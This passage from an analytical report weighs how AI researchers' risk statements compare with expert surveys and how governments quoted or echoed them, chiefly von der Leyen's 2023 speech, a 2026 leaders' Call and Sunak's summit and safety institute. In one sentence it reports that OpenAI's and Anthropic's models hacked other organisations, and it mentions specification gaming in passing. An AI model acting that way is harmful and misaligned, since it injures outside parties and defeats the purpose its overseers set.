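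O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, and it is one as far as researchers' everyday priorities go. But it does not conflict with a median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The team also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, though many signatories of the extinction statement would regard failed alignment as the main route to extinction.

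The survey has a lower response rate than the one from 2023. The team invited 99,516 researchers with papers online and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis includes 4,260 respondents, about 4% of those invited. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three other surveys from 2025. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and found that the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In an AAAI survey, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 experts it surveyed, like the public, wanted more regulation.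 All of these surveys predate the breach at Hugging Face and the statements of summer 2026, so they cannot show whether researchers have since become more alarmed.

### How many researchers could sign the extinction statement?

None of these teams asked researchers whether they would sign, but the 2023 answers allow an estimate of how many could have signed without contradicting themselves.

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, which was their closest question to the statement's call for priority. Of the respondents, 70% answered "more" or "much more", and all of those people could have signed the statement if they thought the risk was real at all.

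A stricter reader might also require a signatory to give extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance, as 57.8% of respondents did. On that reading, between 28% and 58% of respondents could have signed. The range is wide because the published figures do not show how many met both conditions. The upper limit assumes that everyone in the 57.8% also wanted more safety research, and the lower limit assumes that the 30% who did not want more were all in that group.

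The looser figure of 70% is fairer because the signatories named no probability, but it is still only a rough guide. The definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to interpret, so some of the 70% may have had other risks in mind. Some respondents outside the 70% may have thought society already gave safety the right priority, and they could also have signed.

How much priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what people can do about it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify a global effort. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can therefore both sign the sentence in good faith.

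Researchers are likely to disagree about what to do next. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Only 4.8% chose "much slower", the answer closest to what the pause letter called for. The question was not about a six-month halt, so the answers don't measure support for one. But they suggest that most researchers would not have supported slowing down, even if most took the risk seriously.

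Individual researchers can hold the same mix of views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. It found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have held both views. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve serious work even if its most vocal advocates exaggerate it.

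Field found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety research, and suggested that ignorance explains some of the scepticism. But the correlations are weak, and the causation could run the other way, because a researcher who finds the subject implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

### Rival statements

Researchers who dislike a statement sometimes publish one of their own. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, objected. They supported some of the letter's demands, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In *Statement from the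 listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they traced the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The two camps agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both wanted new rules and a way for people to tell real media from synthetic. They disagreed about which harms come first, and about whether to describe AI as a future agent with its own powers or as a product that companies sell now.

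Researchers are also divided over openness. On the eve of the Bletchley summit in 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories, including Yann LeCun, argued that open access and public scrutiny make AI safer. They accepted that AI could do harm, but feared that governments would respond by leaving the technology to a few companies.

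The same argument returned in July 2026 with much more money behind it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The signatories concede that nobody can recall a model once it is released. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

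All 25 of the original signatories were organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By early August there were 235, according to Willison, and OpenAI had joined them. The letter is therefore evidence of what companies want, not a consensus statement by researchers. OpenAI also backed *Pacing the Frontier*, which is awkward but not contradictory, since the letter concerns who may have the models and *Pacing the Frontier* concerns how fast AI should improve itself. The two could still conflict in practice, because an agreement among a few laboratories to slow down would be less effective if anyone could download a comparable model and carry on.

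The rival camp may be closer to the views of ordinary researchers on this question. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most of their respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the team did not define the term.

### Distraction and commercial interest

Critics of the warnings say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people suffer today and serves the business interests of some signatories. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the pause letter ignored active harms and that its account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors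 included Elon Musk's foundation.

The Center for AI Safety replied to the first complaint in *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, a week after it published the extinction statement. The newsletter describes extinction as one risk among several, alongside misinformation, bias and cyberattacks, and points out that some remedies cover them all. For example, making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause would cover both copyright violations and chemical weapons. The center also endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a group better known for its work on present harms.

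This answer is reasonable where the same remedies address both present harms and future risks, as liability and human oversight do. But a threshold for automated AI research does not help someone denied a loan by a biased system, and legislators who spend a session on that threshold have less time to address biased systems.

There are commercial interests on every side. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly have held back OpenAI while other companies, including the employers of many signatories, caught up. In the debate over open-weight models, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic, the most prominent sceptic of open weights at the frontier, sells access to closed models.

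A company's signature is less informative when the company would profit from what it asks for, though its claim may still be true. AI Impacts, by contrast, promised its survey respondents anonymity, so they could gain neither publicity nor a commercial advantage by expressing alarm. Half of them still put the risk at 5% or more. Critics have noted that AI Impacts received money from backers of campaigns on existential risk. That is a fair reason to examine its questions closely, but it does not give the respondents a motive to express alarm.

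### Experiments on the public, experts and legislators

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in the United States and Britain whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in all, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, and compared the effects of different portrayals of AI risk. People who had just read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

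That is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction objection. It does not address the version about legislative time and research money, which are limited even if readers can worry about two things at once.

Warnings about extinction may do little to win support for preventing it, even if they also do little damage to other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the team work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have practical experience of the problem and also a stake in the results.

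A consensus statement warns of a risk and also tells readers that experts agree about it. According to the gateway belief model, a theory in psychology, people who learn that scientists agree adjust their own beliefs, and then their support for policy. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments on the model. Consensus messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI, but the result may not apply to warnings of catastrophe. Such messages also require a consensus to report, and researchers broadly agree that safety deserves more work but disagree about how likely extinction is.

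Experts' opinions seem harder to change. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a neutral news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

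There is one substantial field experiment on legislators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes how researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information and some received only a description of the organisation. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain description, and expert information did no better, according to The Living Library. One story was about competition with China and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. In a summary for LSE (2024), the researchers add that arguments about economic competitiveness and ethical harm were equally engaging, whatever the legislator's party.

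This result counts against the idea that a list of eminent names carries special weight with politicians, though the emails did not include such a list and nobody tested a warning of extinction. Clicks are also weak evidence of how politicians would vote. Other evidence on policymakers is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

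Evidence that a statement changed public opinion does not show that it influenced governments. Voters can become more worried without changing how they vote, and ministers can act on a scientist's advice while the public pays no attention. Ministers can also influence voters, because a prime minister who repeats a warning gives it far more publicity than the researchers who wrote it could. Effects on governments are also harder to test, since researchers can randomly assign headlines to readers but cannot randomly assign warnings to governments. A rise in public concern after a statement may have begun before it. The Center for AI Safety itself cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future, and said that the extinction statement affirmed a growing sentiment.

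## Quotations and echoes in official documents

Searching a government's speeches, strategies, parliamentary debates, hearings, resolutions and declarations is the obvious way to find out whether it noticed a researchers' statement. Such a search can establish that an official cited or echoed the statement, and can also reveal claims of influence that the dates rule out.

### How to search the record

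A search for quotations of a statement can use its name, its central sentence or its distinctive phrases. Searching by name works badly for the extinction statement, because politicians who quote it tend to identify it by its signatories. For example, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed quoted its central sentence in full when he opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber of the British House of Commons. He attributed it to "hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

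Mohamed quoted the whole sentence, but Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, quoted only the first half on 8 January 2026: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (transcript in Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, so a search for the whole sentence would miss his quotation. He added that in his opinion this should be *the* global priority.

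Fairfax probably took the sentence from the campaign group ControlAI, which he thanked for helping him prepare the speech. Both he and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* leave out the same comparison and credit the warning to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, in that order. His speech came more than two and a half years after the researchers published the sentence.

Neither man spoke for the government. A minister replies at the end of a Westminster Hall debate, but members cannot vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so Mohamed could only make a minister listen to the warning. It also matters who is speaking in transcripts of hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology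 industry. Someone who mentions a statement in such a transcript may be a witness who signed it.

A search of speeches and debates would miss some responses. For example, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied to the extinction statement on Twitter.

Databases of policy documents offer a more systematic method, but they suit some statements much better than others. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) describes Overton, which calls itself the largest, as covering more than a thousand sources, including governments, think tanks and international bodies, and tracking the scholarly publications they cite. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is the easiest of the statements to trace this way because it appeared in a journal, whereas a sentence on a campaign group's web page has no volume or page number for a database to match. For example, *The Annual AI Governance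 Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the paper as reference 200, directly after the first *International AI Safety Report*.

Even a journal article can influence a government without being cited. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that government documents in Overton are less likely to cite academic research than those of other organisations. A low citation count could therefore reflect how civil servants write, and comparing a ministry's count with a think tank's would be unfair to the ministry.

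Nobody appears to have published a count of how often official documents cite the AI statements; five web searches and two searches of a preprint archive found none. The nearest figure comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which found that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement in the sixteen months after the group started with no contacts in December 2024. That figure counts politicians who endorsed a campaign, and about three full-time advisers worked to recruit them. The campaign also asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the extinction statement does not mention.

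Anyone who attempted a count would first have to make many decisions. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a project that used software to analyse British parliamentary speeches on AI from 2015 to 2022. The researchers expected a simple task, but half a year later they stressed how much depended on their choices about filtering, sampling and cut-offs. For the extinction statement, the choices would include whether to count Fairfax's half-sentence and whether to count remarks by members who are not ministers.

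The absence of a quotation or echo also takes some interpretation. On 10 August 2026, thirteen days after the launch of *Pacing the Frontier*, 19 members of the US House of Representatives asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their letter does not mention the employees' warning, which would have supported the request. The members cited the recent incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations, and company heads' own predictions of mass unemployment.

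They may not have known about the employees' statement, or may have thought a break-in would persuade the Speaker more than a forecast. One web search and one news search found no official text that names *Pacing the Frontier*, but two searches are far too few to conclude that governments ignored it.

### Von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament

The clearest quotation of any of the statements came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, on 13 September 2023, fifteen weeks after the extinction statement. In the AI section of her annual speech to the European Parliament, the *2023 State of the Union Address*, she began with the technology's benefits for healthcare, productivity and the climate. She then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats", said that "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" had recently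 issued a warning, and read out the extinction statement's single sentence in full.

She did not name the Center for AI Safety or any signatory. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind existential risk, says she "echoed" the center's warning. By the definitions used here she cited it, since she repeated the sentence word for word and described its signatories.

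Von der Leyen followed the quotation with a plan for a global framework built on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation". The guardrails were the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. She had promised legislation in her 2019 political guidelines, and by the time of the speech the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the act, which became law in 2024. The Commission had proposed the act before the extinction statement was published, so the statement cannot have prompted the proposal, but it may have helped von der Leyen argue for adopting it quickly.

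Von der Leyen announced that, to guide innovation, the EU would let AI start-ups train their models on its supercomputers. Agence Europe put this announcement in its headline, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. The signatories had not asked for it, and some of them might have objected, because it would help more companies build the technology they were warning about. The initiative is compatible with their warning if the start-ups' models stay well behind the frontier, but von der Leyen did not make that argument in the speech.

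On governance, she praised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and said the world needed "a similar body for AI". Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would take part and would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. She hoped this would allow a fast, globally coordinated response.

Two later projects resemble that proposal: the report that the British government commissioned from Bengio within two months, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel is closer to what von der Leyen described because it is permanent and belongs to a global organisation. Its annual reports also come out much faster than IPCC assessments, which take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But technology companies have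 no seats of their own on the Panel.

The United Nations traces the Panel to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that member states adopted in 2024. A search found no source that credits von der Leyen's speech. She may have helped make the idea respectable, but the evidence shows only that she proposed such a body and that other institutions later set up a similar one.

The signatories of the extinction statement had not proposed a scientific body or any other specific measure, so even proof that her speech led to the Panel would not show that a government had acted on the statement. Two of her three proposals would have made equal sense in a speech that did not mention extinction.

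Critics of the AI industry also consider the speech important. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that policymakers used to worry about proven harms. It cites a US government document from 2016 and a Commission document from 2021, neither of which listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, von der Leyen was repeating the words of an open letter about extinction. The contrast is real, but an American document from earlier in 2023 complicates the idea that open letters brought existential risk into official language.

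### The US research plan came first

On 23 May 2023 the Biden administration published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, a plan for federal spending on AI research. Under the fourth of its nine strategies, on safety and security, officials wrote that long-term risks remained, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". In the same paragraph they mentioned the danger of entangling AI in every part of daily life, and specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task its designers wanted. They concluded that such risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

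Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety described the plan in its newsletter, in an item about the extinction statement. Under a heading about policymakers paying attention, staff recalled that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction risk a few months earlier. They wrote that the administration was now "striking a different tune" and cited the research plan as evidence. They did not claim outright that the statement had caused the change, but a reader could easily have inferred that it had.

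The dates rule it out. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), which announced the plan, is also dated 23 May, and the center published its statement on 30 May. Officials could in principle have heard about the sentence while the organisers were collecting signatures, but there is no evidence that they did, and the plan had taken shape well before its release. NITRD's page for the plan (2023) says that it reuses text from the 2016 and 2019 versions, with updates based on a review across government agencies and on responses to a public request for information. (NITRD is the federal programme that coordinates research on computing.)

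Nothing in the paragraph on existential risk points to the pause letter of March 2023, although the letter came before the plan and could have had some influence on it. The officials did not propose pausing anything, and they connected the danger to "self-modifying AI", whereas the letter set its limit by comparison with GPT-4.

The newsletter's evidence for a change of attitude is also weak. Jean-Pierre was reacting to a question at a press briefing, while research officials from across the government wrote the plan. Those officials may have taken existential risk seriously all along without the press secretary knowing or caring. To show that the administration had changed its mind, the center would have needed two statements from the same officials, or a comparison of the 2023 paragraph with the corresponding passages from 2016 and 2019.

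### From *Pacing the Frontier* to the leaders' Call

The best example of an echo so far is a declaration that a group of national leaders issued on 21 September 2026, eight weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* came out. Parts of the two texts are almost the same. The declaration appears on the President of Finland's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The leaders' Call, September 2026 | What changed |
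|---|---|---|
| AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" | Development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" | The leaders use milder words and attribute the warning to "leading scientists and executives" |
| "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" | "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society" | Almost nothing |
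| "may need the option to buy time" | "must act now" | A possible need becomes an immediate duty, and buying time disappears |
| "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | "We must address these risks and strengthen oversight" | The leaders leave out security measures and add a concern about unequal access to AI's benefits |
| Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone | No equivalent | Dropped |
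| The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Companies should test models, governments should coordinate standards, and UN members should explore a new institution | A different set of requests |

In both texts, an opening about realising AI's potential is followed by the same three groups in the same order, and then by the same two aims, addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Two sets of drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at this independently. Phrases such as "strengthen oversight" are common in writing about AI policy and prove nothing by themselves, but the opening is more distinctive. A search for the exact American wording would have missed the match, because the leaders spelled "realise" with an *s* and made "government" plural.

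It is less clear what the sentence about scientists and executives refers to. It fits the employees' statement, which several chief scientists and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed. But a week before the Call, White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow down, and that other major developers had backed him. In July, scientists had issued another warning, the Rome Declaration, which the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes alongside *Pacing the Frontier*. The leaders could have had any or all of these in mind.

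The leaders named none of them, so the Call counts as an echo of *Pacing the Frontier*, and only of its wording. The leaders' "must act now" sounds more urgent than the employees' cautious request, but the two groups asked for different things. The Call does not mention slowing AI development, automated AI research or competitive pressure.

One of the leaders' requests might still be useful for pacing. They suggested an international institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Countries that wanted to slow down together would need a way to verify that everyone was doing so. But the institution could also meet the Call's request by comparing safety tests while development continued at full speed.

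The leaders may have dropped the pacing request because it was addressed to the US government, which was not among the Call's first signatories. They may also have found it too vague, as the Arms Control Association did, or too controversial for a text that many countries had to accept. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched the initiative, according to the President of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Their offices are therefore the most likely to hold drafts that would show why the request was dropped.

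Other texts soon drew on the Call. On 9 November 2026, governments, AI companies and civil society organisations signed a declaration in Paris, published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists the Call by name among earlier efforts that had prepared the ground for cooperation, along with safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul and a meeting of the UN Security Council. *Pacing the Frontier* is not on the list, although OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it and also signed the declaration.

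The Paris declaration cites the Call, which uses the employees' wording without attribution and omits their main point, the request for pacing tools. Counting the declaration as further uptake of *Pacing the Frontier* would therefore overstate that text's influence.

### What a quotation is evidence of

Quoting a statement shows that a politician, or their speechwriter, knows about it. It also shows whose authority the politician expects an audience to respect. Von der Leyen introduced the extinction statement by citing the standing of its signatories and did not explain how AI might cause extinction. The organisers presumably hoped for this when they put so much effort into recruiting eminent names.

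Officials may respect a source without having checked its claims. In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw a statement that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the following year. They said it relied on technology executives' marketing rather than scientific evidence, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their complaint was about a different claim and does not make the extinction warning wrong. But executives had signed that warning too, and nothing in the 2023 speech shows whether the Commission had examined the evidence or simply trusted the signatories.

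Showing that a statement influenced a decision requires evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different. Leaders often look for quotations to support policies they have already chosen, and von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement to promote the AI Act fits that pattern. A statement can also have an effect without being quoted, since officials may act on a warning that they never mention in public.

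## The United Kingdom in 2023: from a statement to a summit and a safety institute

Within six months of the extinction statement, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, founded a state institute to test frontier models and commissioned a scientific report from one of the signatories. No government has a better claim to have acted on the statement, but that claim rests on the timing, and much of what Sunak did had begun before the Center for AI Safety published the statement.

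### What was under way by 30 May

At the end of March 2023, ministers published a white paper, a document that sets out planned policy. According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, they wanted existing regulators to consider principles such as safety, transparency and fairness, and did not want a new AI regulator. In the Budget that month, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised close to £1 billion for a supercomputer and other computing resources for researchers.

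The government next created the Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT.) Published accounts disagree about the date. *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) gives March, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Civil Service World) gives April, and *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* (IET) gives June. The June date, which would put the taskforce after the extinction statement, must be wrong because officials were already describing the taskforce and its £100 million in May.

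The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is a joint statement issued on 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and records Sunak's view that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour. The extinction statement came out six days later, so it did not put existential threats on the British agenda.

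On 27 May the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Sunak believed his government's two-month-old white paper was already out of date. His own MPs were pressing him to host an annual international summit on AI.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) complicates this chronology. It cites two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting, who said Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a worrying declaration that likened AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That can only be the extinction statement, which was still unpublished. Sunak may have seen the text while the organisers were collecting names. They had certainly begun before the launch, since a commenter on the forum page *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that new names had stopped appearing at least a day earlier. Alternatively, the two sources may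 have confused separate conversations when recalling them a year and a half later.

If Sunak saw the statement early, its influence could have begun before 30 May, and the warning could have helped him at that meeting, where he persuaded the companies to let officials test new models before release. But TIME also reports that he invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning for November. So even in the account most favourable to the statement's influence, planning for the summit began before the statement was published.

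### Sunak's replies

Sunak first responded publicly by sharing the statement on Twitter with the words "The government is looking very carefully at this." The same day, he told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. He pointed to his meeting with the company heads the week before as grounds for reassurance.

The Center for AI Safety also listed that meeting in its newsletter, next to Sunak's tweet. The meeting came before the center's statement, as did the American research plan, which the center had also listed.

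Government policy did not change immediately. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, quoted the statement in full on 31 May and described the government as "keenly light touch". At London Tech Week in mid-June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. Asked whether he believed in an existential risk, he began with jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He then mentioned "very significant risks that some would call existential", attributing that judgement to others.

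His fullest reply came in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, read out the whole sentence and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He said he was doing so that day in three ways.

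This is strong evidence for "acted on", although Sunak cannot have meant that the statement caused everything on his list. The first item was safety testing, including a new institute, and the second was the summit. The third was a set of policies for spreading the benefits of AI, including a supercomputer costing almost £1 billion, which Hunt had already promised in March. Sunak probably used the statement to justify a programme he had assembled for several reasons.

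Judging by the sums in the speech, Britain gave AI safety a higher priority than other governments did, but did not prioritize it over its own spending on other technology. Sunak said the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He also promised another £100 million for using AI to find medical treatments and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.

### How closely the measures match the statement

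The signatories had asked only that AI risk be made a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's press release also called for global action, with the same level of effort the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Several of Sunak's measures loosely fit that description, but none fits it closely enough to show that the statement prompted it.

| Measure | Where it stood on 30 May 2023 | Match with the statement |
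|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | Running, with £100 million | None needed; it came first |
| Early access to companies' models, announced in June | Agreed in outline on 24 May, by TIME's account | None; the signatories did not mention testing |
| Summit, announced in June and held on 1–2 November | MPs were asking for one; ministers had announced nothing | Loose; a "global priority" suggests a global meeting |
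| AI Safety Institute, announced on 26 October | The taskforce existed, but a permanent institute did not | Loose; it put public effort into the risk |
| Scientific report, commissioned on 2 November | No public sign of it | None; the signatories did not ask for a review |

The summit is the best candidate for a UK government action that the statement influenced. Sunak announced it in June, around his first visit to the White House, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" over the one-sentence statement. The article mentions both events but cites no one who says that one led to the other. Conservative MPs had wanted a summit before the statement appeared, so the statement could at most have hastened the decision or shifted the agenda towards extreme risks.

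According to the Institute for Government, the summit produced an agreement for governments to test AI models and for developers to submit them. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found little detail on how governments would access the models, and TIME described the progress in its headline as "limited, but meaningful".

The institute grew directly out of the taskforce, which was funded before the statement on AI risk, so it looks like the statement's least likely result. But the taskforce's purpose shifted over the summer. In the joint statement of 24 May, the companies promised to work with it on improving public services, with safety as a further task. By June, when ministers appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* was putting "vital AI safety research" first. The government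 renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November. Most of this focus on safety came after the statement on AI risk, which is the best evidence of influence in the sequence, though a new chair with his own ideas could have had the same effect.

Of the measures researchers had asked for, the institute comes closest to the auditing and publicly funded safety research proposed in the pause letter of March 2023. The taskforce appeared within weeks of that letter. But Sunak rejected the letter's call for new regulators when he told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

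The scientific report was more likely modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than on either statement. Sunak said that he took inspiration from the panel, as von der Leyen had done six weeks earlier. By 19 October, Fortune (2023) was reporting that Britain had proposed an expert panel to write an annual report. British officials could have borrowed von der Leyen's idea or had it independently, since the climate panel is the obvious precedent for giving governments a shared scientific view.

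### Persuasion, advisers or ambition

The simplest explanation, that the statement persuaded ministers, cannot account for the taskforce or for Sunak having given up on his white paper by 27 May. It does fit what he did afterwards. He answered the statement at once, quoted it five months later and said publicly that such warnings obliged him to act. If TIME's sources are right, he was also troubled enough to raise it with the signatories in person.

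A second possibility is that the same people backed the statement and influenced the policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement and, as The Independent noted, advised the government on AI. He and the other company heads could raise their fears with Sunak in person, and did so before the statement was published.

Sunak also relied on advisers who moved easily between government and the AI companies. According to a profile in TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023 and led the negotiations at the summit. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the work on Bletchley and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Henry de Zoete*. Neither profile connects its subject with the extinction statement.

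Critics are more suspicious of the people who influenced Sunak. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* repeats the objection about distraction from present harms and cites a Politico article by Laurie Clarke with a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans.

The form of the British measures does suit the companies. Their promise of "early or priority access" was voluntary and vague. According to TIME, when officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request, partly because they found they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it. Since they had no legal power to demand anything, they thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies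 than to insist. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the tests.

This weakens the case that the statement was a separate cause, because three of its most important signatories were already in private contact with the prime minister. Their warnings may still have been sincere, since a company head can fear a technology and still prefer a testing agreement to a licensing law.

The remaining explanation is that events and national ambition motivated everyone. OpenAI had followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Britain wanted a part in what came next. The MPs who pressed for a summit wanted to put the country at the forefront of the response, and Sanchez-Graells thought Sunak's bid could be a calculated move to boost the technology industry. Sunak was open about this motive, telling the Royal Society that making the UK a global leader in safe AI would attract more jobs and investment.

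Only this last explanation covers everything that happened before 24 May, but it does not explain why Sunak chose extreme risks as Britain's speciality rather than AI in medicine, jobs or copyright. The influence of the advisers and company heads explains that choice better. Most likely, ChatGPT and ambition prompted the government to act, the advisers and company heads steered it towards frontier safety, and the statement gave Sunak a public authority to quote and perhaps a reason to hurry.

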